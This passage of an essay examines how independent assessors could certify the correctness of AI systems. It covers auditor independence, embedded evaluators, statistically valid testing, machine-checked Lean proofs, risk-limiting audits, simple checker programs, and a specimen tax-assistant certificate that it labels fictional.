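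The threat of liability can make assessors more careful, but here liability was slow and unpredictable. The Aix judgment came 16 years after the November 2004 audit, and the outcome depended heavily on the country where a woman sued. A scheme for AI could avoid some of this uncertainty by listing the records an assessor must compare. For example, if a developer says its best model answers all of a hospital's requests, records of computing time should show enough use of that model to answer them. Unannounced tests through an ordinary customer's account would also help.

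### Remedies proposed for AI

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a system similar in part to the Gujarat experiment. A federal body would oversee AI auditing firms, accredit them against minimum standards and assign them to audits. AI companies that joined would pay fees to finance the auditors. Because the companies would not choose their own auditors, a favourable report would do less to win an auditor its next contract.

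However, the fees are "opt-in", so the developers with the most to hide could stay out and hire a more accommodating auditor. To prevent this, buyers would have to insist on audits from the clearinghouse. Neutral assignment could also give developers auditors without the right expertise, since a firm that is good at testing programming tools may know little about drug doses. And by the proposal's own account, partisan influence on federal agencies is likely to grow after recent Supreme Court decisions. In audits of accuracy, that influence could affect which reference answers count as true.

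An independent audit is of little use if it examines the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, also from September 2026, warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

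The British government wants more independent assessors, partly for economic reasons. DSIT forecasts that the UK's AI assurance market could grow to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI come down. But lenient firms can also attract plenty of clients, so growth alone would not show that assessments were any good. Accrediting every firm immediately would not help much either, because an accreditation body needs an agreed method to judge a laboratory against, and none yet exists for measuring the accuracy of a general-purpose model. Work on methods and training should probably come first.

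Audit firms tend to be keener on accreditation. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the White House Accord does not define who may assess the companies or what independence requires. She recommends minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of assessors' work. These suggestions are sensible, but the article discloses that her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, and stricter entry requirements could keep out cheaper competitors. None of the four measures would stop a developer from choosing and paying its own assessor.

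Two AI companies have tried giving outsiders much closer access. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

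An embedded assessor is much better placed than a visiting one to notice that customers are getting a different model from the one tested. But embedded assessors are less independent than bank examiners, because they are there by the companies' agreement, whereas a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away. Redactions can be reasonable when they protect trade secrets or security, but a buyer needs to know whether a redaction affects the error rate.

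### What changes when the claim is about correctness

Assessors who certify correctness would have less reason than those who certify security to fear that an outsider will expose a lenient report. A researcher who extracts a secret key from a certified chip, as happened with EUCLEAK, proves that the chip has a flaw. But a certificate for an error rate below 1% allows almost 10,000 wrong answers in a million, so a patient who received a wrong dose could not prove from that one error that the assessor was careless. Someone would have to collect and grade a large sample, and the developer could still argue that the sample was unrepresentative.

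Buyers can also check some answers for correctness themselves. A hospital pharmacist can look up a dose, whereas few hospitals could test a chip's encryption. If hospitals reviewed random samples of answers and published the results, they would do much the same job as the engineers in Gujarat, and assessors who expected these reviews would have a reason to be careful.

Buyers who already have experts are best placed to keep an assessor honest. A person who asks a model about tax or medicine usually does so because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice a mistake until it has done harm. They depend on the assessor far more than a hospital with its own experts does, and they are less likely to be able to find out who paid for the assessment.

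## What could a correctness certificate cover, and what evidence would it need?

An assessor can't list everything people will ask a general-purpose model, but it could certify something narrower, such as one application built on the model or only the answers that come with evidence a program can check. It could also certify a finished batch of results, or an ordinary program that limits what the model can do.

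| What the assessor certifies | What the buyer no longer has to trust | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| One application in a defined domain | The developer's own test results | It covers only questions like those in the sample |
| Answers with checkable evidence | The model | Programs can check the answers to few kinds of question |
| A finished batch of results | The model and the software around it | Someone must keep the original records, and mistakes must be reversible |
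| A checker around the model | The model, for errors the checker covers | Errors that look normal get through |

### One application in a defined domain

In 2019 the certifier TÜV AUSTRIA and Johannes Kepler University Linz began writing a catalogue of requirements for AI systems. In 2023 they and a research partner set up a joint venture, TRUSTIFAI, to make audits based on it more widely available. The current catalogue centres on what Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, call "functional trustworthiness". It requires:

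- a definition of the application's domain that is precise enough for someone to draw random examples from it;
- minimum performance requirements, which the developer derives from an analysis of the risks;
- a statistical test on independent random examples that had no influence on the model's development.

Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification, because nobody can rule out that the questions have leaked into the training.

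The definition of the domain has to include the sampling procedure. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. Suppose it judges 85% of blue parts correctly but only 5% of red ones. A random sample of the factory's output gives an accuracy of 69%, while a sample with equal numbers of each colour gives 45%. Both figures are correct, so a buyer needs to know the sampling procedure to interpret them.

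The test also has to allow for luck. If a model must be at least 90% accurate, getting 94 out of 100 answers right is not enough to pass, but getting 188 out of 200 right is, because a score of 94% is less likely to be luck on a longer test.

TÜV AUSTRIA has used the catalogue to audit several AI systems in production, and Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes from such audits. Some developers had put images from one video into both the training data and the test data. Others had tested a product only on data from German-speaking countries, although they planned to sell it across Europe.

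The scheme is not accredited, and outsiders can't easily examine its requirements. The first edition, *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), promised to make the requirements public but offered the catalogue on request by e-mail. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) found that other auditors could not use the catalogue directly because it was still not public.

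Schweighofer and colleagues leave certifying models without a specific intended use to future work. Nessler and colleagues had suggested a partial solution: certifying a chat assistant's responses to typical first prompts. They excluded the rest of the conversation because a dissatisfied user keeps rephrasing a request until the desired answer appears. A random sample of prompts can't predict what answers this rephrasing will produce.

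*A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on how to organise the evidence. In this scheme, a certification authority specifies which behaviours are compatible with a property, such as security, and how to check for them. An accredited laboratory then checks the model's original training, its adaptation to the task, its responses to prompts, and whatever it produces, such as a file of code. The certificate contains the authority's plan and the evidence, so a buyer can see what the laboratory did.

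The scheme certifies properties other than correctness, partly because Bena and colleagues consider accuracy scores unsuitable for free-form answers. But their trial shows how much the result depends on the pass rule. One application wrote configuration files for running software, and it passed the security check if at least one of ten files contained three mandatory safeguards. With the model CodeLlama and one style of prompt, it passed with only one secure file, so a customer who generated a single file would probably have received an insecure one. If each file had a 10% chance of being secure, the application would pass about 65% of such tests.

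Bena and colleagues point out that developers often generate several outputs and keep the best. This helps customers only if the product itself picks out the secure file, so a test of correctness should grade the answer a customer would receive. Bena and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme is still of limited practical use because the authority has to define every acceptable behaviour by hand.

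### Answers that come with a proof

In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines. Reading them all at one line a second, without a break, would take about five months.

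Nobody has to read them all, because Lean's central program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. It applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so people can rely on a proof it accepts even if the model that wrote it often makes mistakes. Human checking is slower. When Andrew Wiles presented his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and he needed a year to repair it.

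People still have to check what the computer has proved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. If they had accidentally required the exponent n to be greater than 2 and less than 3, no whole number would have qualified, and Lean would have accepted a trivial proof of a worthless statement. Lean's documentation warns that a successful check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches its intended meaning.

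For proofs from a source that may be dishonest, Lean's documentation recommends a program called comparator. A person first writes the statement on a trusted computer and leaves the proof blank. As Lean's description of the program explains, comparator then:

1. processes the person's file and the submitted proof in isolation from the rest of the computer;
2. confirms that the statement and all the definitions it uses are the same in both;
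3. confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms;
4. runs the proof through the kernel again.

For Fermat's theorem, comparator confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main public library of mathematics in Lean.

The checker can be wrong too, and people found several faults in the summer of 2026. Lean (2026) released a fix in July for a kernel bug that let a malicious program get a false statement accepted, though the bug did not affect the recommended comparator check. Days later, someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The disproof exploited another kernel bug. The developers released a fix an hour after that bug was reported, according to the account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

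The security company Trail of Bits then got Lean to display a bogus short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that when two parts of Lean cut the same piece out of a text, one returned nothing and the other returned the whole text. Lean could derive any statement from that contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and a list of the proof's axioms revealed an extra one that made the proof depend on Lean's compiler. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms, and two external checkers have accepted it.

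These faults are a good reason to use more than one checker, but they are a much smaller problem than having to trust the model. An assessor could certify a checker once, and customers could run it on every answer. The same approach works for a timetable that must have no clashes or a schedule that must stay within a budget. It does not work for deciding whether a taxpayer's spare room counts as a home office, because someone first has to judge how the rule applies to the room.

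### Results that people can check afterwards

Some American election officials check the result of each election against the paper ballots, as well as relying on laboratory tests of their scanners. In 2006 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack of NIST called the underlying idea software independence. A voting system has this property if an undetected mistake in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the result. Version 2.0 of the federal voting-system guidelines requires it.

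Paper ballots make such a check possible, but someone has to carry it out. The statistician Philip Stark developed the risk-limiting audit for this purpose, and Colorado carried out the first statewide ones in 2017. One common version works like this:

1. Officials store the ballots securely and list how many are in each container.
2. They set a risk limit, such as 5%. This is the largest chance that the audit will confirm the wrong winner.
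3. They draw ballots at random, often after rolling dice in public to start the selection, and people read each ballot.
4. They update a score after each ballot and stop when it reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a limit of 5%.
5. If the score never gets there, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the machine result.

Suppose the scanners report that Lee beat Diaz by 60% to 40%. The score starts at 1. Each ballot for Lee multiplies it by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each ballot for Diaz multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If 62 of the first 100 ballots are for Lee, the score is about 17, so the officials keep drawing. With 63, it would be about 25, which is enough to stop.

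If the election was really a tie, the next ballot is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.2 or by 0.8. These average to 1, so the score doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. If Diaz really won, the chance is even smaller. When the reported result is right, an audit needs about 150 ballots on average for a 60–40 election and about 3,800 for a 52–48 election, even if millions of people voted.

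A tax office could do something similar after a model has sorted 200,000 expense claims. Auditors would draw claims at random, compare the model's decisions with the receipts, and have staff redo the batch if they found too many mistakes. The certificate would cover the finished batch, so it would not depend on which model did the work or whether its developer had recently changed it.

This kind of audit works only if the office has records that the model did not create. If a model writes the only summary of a phone call and the office deletes the recording, auditors have nothing to compare the summary with. There must also be time to correct mistakes, which rules out most medical advice. The audit supports a conclusion about the whole batch, not about each item. Officials can confirm who won an election even if the scanners misread a few ballots, but a person whose claim the model wrongly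 rejected cares about that one decision.

### A simple program that limits the model

Engineers sometimes use a complicated system for normal operation and keep a simpler one as a backup for safety. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler backup that uses control laws from the older 747. The sophisticated controller flies as long as the aircraft stays within conditions the backup could handle. Engineers can therefore concentrate their strictest checks on the backup.

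A hospital could put a similar check around a dosing model, using a short program that looks up the drug's published maximum dose and blocks anything higher. An assessor could test that program by conventional methods and certify that no dose above the listed maximum reaches the pharmacist. If the maximum is 5 milligrams, the program will block a reply of 50 milligrams, but it will still let through a reply of 4 milligrams for a patient who needs 1.

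Suppose 2% of the model's doses are wrong and half of those exceed the maximum. The checker removes the errors that are probably the most dangerous, but about 1% of the doses that reach the pharmacist are still wrong. Rules that account for the patient's weight and kidney function could catch more of them. But with enough such rules, the checker could calculate the dose itself, as UpDoc's fixed rules apparently do, and the model would only have to collect the information.

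The assessor has to test the checker separately from the model, because a good model will rarely produce the dangerous answers the checker is meant to stop. Schweighofer and colleagues list failing to test such safeguards in isolation as a typical mistake. The assessor should also measure how often the checker blocks correct answers, since staff who see many false alarms may start to ignore it.

### A specimen certificate for tax questions

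Most of a tax assistant's answers cannot be formally proved, and a taxpayer may act on an answer before anyone can audit it. The best option is therefore to certify the application and use a program to check any arithmetic. The certificate below and its results are fictional.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Assistant 4.2, with a fixed model, instructions, settings, search tool and document collection |
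| Scope | The first question in a conversation, from an individual, on US federal income tax for 2026, where published rules settle the answer |
| Not covered | Follow-up questions, state taxes, disputed interpretations and attempts to trick the assistant |
| Claim | At most 1% of answered questions wrong, with 95% confidence |
| Sample | 1,700 answered questions, drawn at random from those customers asked after the developer had fixed the version; at most 10 errors allowed |
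| Result | 7 errors: 5 in 170 answers on foreign income, 2 in 1,530 on everything else |
| Declined | 300 of the 2,000 questions drawn (15%) |
| Grading | Two tax specialists working separately; a third settles disagreements |
| Changes | A full test on new questions for each new version; a shorter test when a tax rule changes |
| Monitoring | 300 random answers a month, with an alarm at 8 errors in a month or 17 in three months |
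| Withdrawal | A failed retest, an undeclared change, a different product for customers, or misleading advertising |

**Sample.** An assistant with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing by making 10 or fewer errors in 1,700 answers, calculated as in the earlier tables. One with a 0.5% error rate would pass about 76% of the time, and one with a 0.3% rate about 98%, so a cautious developer would aim for 0.3%. The assessor draws each question separately to avoid clusters of related questions.

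**Topics.** The fictional assistant passes easily, with an overall error rate of 0.4%, but it got 2.9% of the sampled answers on foreign income wrong. Because that sample had only 170 answers, the true rate could be about 6%. Anyone with a foreign pension needs the error rate for foreign income more than the overall rate. The assessor should also publish the seven wrong answers, because one mistake might cost a taxpayer $20 and another $20,000.

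**Declined questions.** The assessor draws questions until the assistant has answered 1,700, and reports how many it declined. Without this figure, a developer could meet the 1% limit by letting the assistant answer only easy questions about deadlines. Asking for a missing fact, such as whether the taxpayer is married, counts as declining. If the assistant guesses the fact without saying so, the answer counts as wrong.

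**Grading.** Before they see the assistant's reply, the specialists write a reference answer for each question and cite the published rule. They also remove unclear or out-of-scope questions then, so that nobody can later call a question ambiguous because the assistant got it wrong. An answer is wrong if it would lead the taxpayer to the wrong amount, form, deadline or entitlement. If two specialists each spend 15 minutes on each of the 2,000 questions, grading takes 1,000 hours, which is affordable for a product with many thousands of customers.

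The assessor also plants 100 wrong answers. If the specialists catch them all, they probably miss fewer than 3% of wrong answers, which hardly affects the result.

**Changes.** Testing every update gives inadequate versions more chances to pass by luck. To limit this risk, Schweighofer and colleagues suggest fixed sequence testing, in which each new version may take the test only if every earlier one has passed. No later version can be tested unless the first inadequate one passes, so the chance of ever certifying an inadequate version stays at 5% or less.

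Under the specimen's rules, a failure ends the series. The developer can keep offering the last version that passed, but must apply again for any other version. A new application restarts the count, so a public register should show every failure.

If a tax rule changes during the year, the developer may update the documents under the certificate, provided the assistant correctly answers 299 new questions about the changed rule, which is enough to support the 1% claim for that rule.

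**Monitoring.** When grading is expensive, Schweighofer and colleagues recommend watching for changes in what people ask. They prove that, if the right answers stay the same, the error rate can't rise by more than the difference between the old and new mixes of questions. Suppose foreign income grows from 10% to 20% of questions and nothing else changes. The limit on the rise is then 10 percentage points, though the assistant's actual error rate would go from about 0.4% to 0.7%. That limit is too loose to support a 1% claim, so the assessor has to keep grading real answers.

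If the error rate rose to 2%, the monthly alarm would go off only about one month in four, but a check on the three-month total would detect the rise about 62% of the time. Some of the monitoring questions should come from ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't identify.

An alarm suspends the certificate until the assistant passes a new test. The assessor withdraws the certificate at once if the developer has secretly changed the product or given customers a different model from the one tested. The assessor could also withdraw it if the developer refused to correct a claim that it covers state taxes or follow-up questions.

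### Should the certificate cover outcomes instead?

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues would probably object that this certificate measures the wrong thing. Their paper, *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), distinguishes outputs, such as test scores and refusal rates, from outcomes, which are a system's effects on people and institutions over time. They examined ten standards, laws, labels and other tools and found none that required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. They want independent bodies to certify deployed systems, with higher tiers for systems with stronger evidence of good outcomes.

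The tax assistant could answer 99.6% of questions correctly while its users still filed incorrect tax returns, because they misread the answers, asked about the wrong rule or relied on a follow-up that the certificate did not cover. The people whose questions it declined may also have been the ones who most needed help.

However, an assessor needs a stated requirement to test against, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge that no mature, widely adopted measures of benefit exist. Even with an agreed measure, such as the share of tax returns with a mistake, the assessor would need a comparison group, because people make mistakes for many reasons unrelated to the assistant. A randomised trial would need about 13,500 taxpayers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 9%. Someone would then have to check about 27,000 returns, and the developer would probably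 have replaced the tested version before the results arrived.

In response to concerns about feasibility, Papakonstantinou and colleagues say that developers already collect much of the necessary evidence, such as monitoring logs and incident reports. Those records would be useful for a basic tier, but they mostly show what a system did and where it failed, and they do not show whether its users were better off.

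Some of their other criticisms are about testing a model in isolation, and only once, before release. The specimen avoids much of this because the assessor tests the whole service on customers' own questions and keeps checking after issuing the certificate. A developer can also reasonably take responsibility for whether its assistant states the tax rules correctly, but has much less control over what people then write on their returns.

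A scheme could combine the two approaches by requiring correct answers for its basic tier and evidence of better tax returns for a higher one, since an assistant that gets the rules wrong is unlikely to help people file correctly. Until a trial produces that evidence, the developer should advertise only the error rate, the share of questions declined and the scope.
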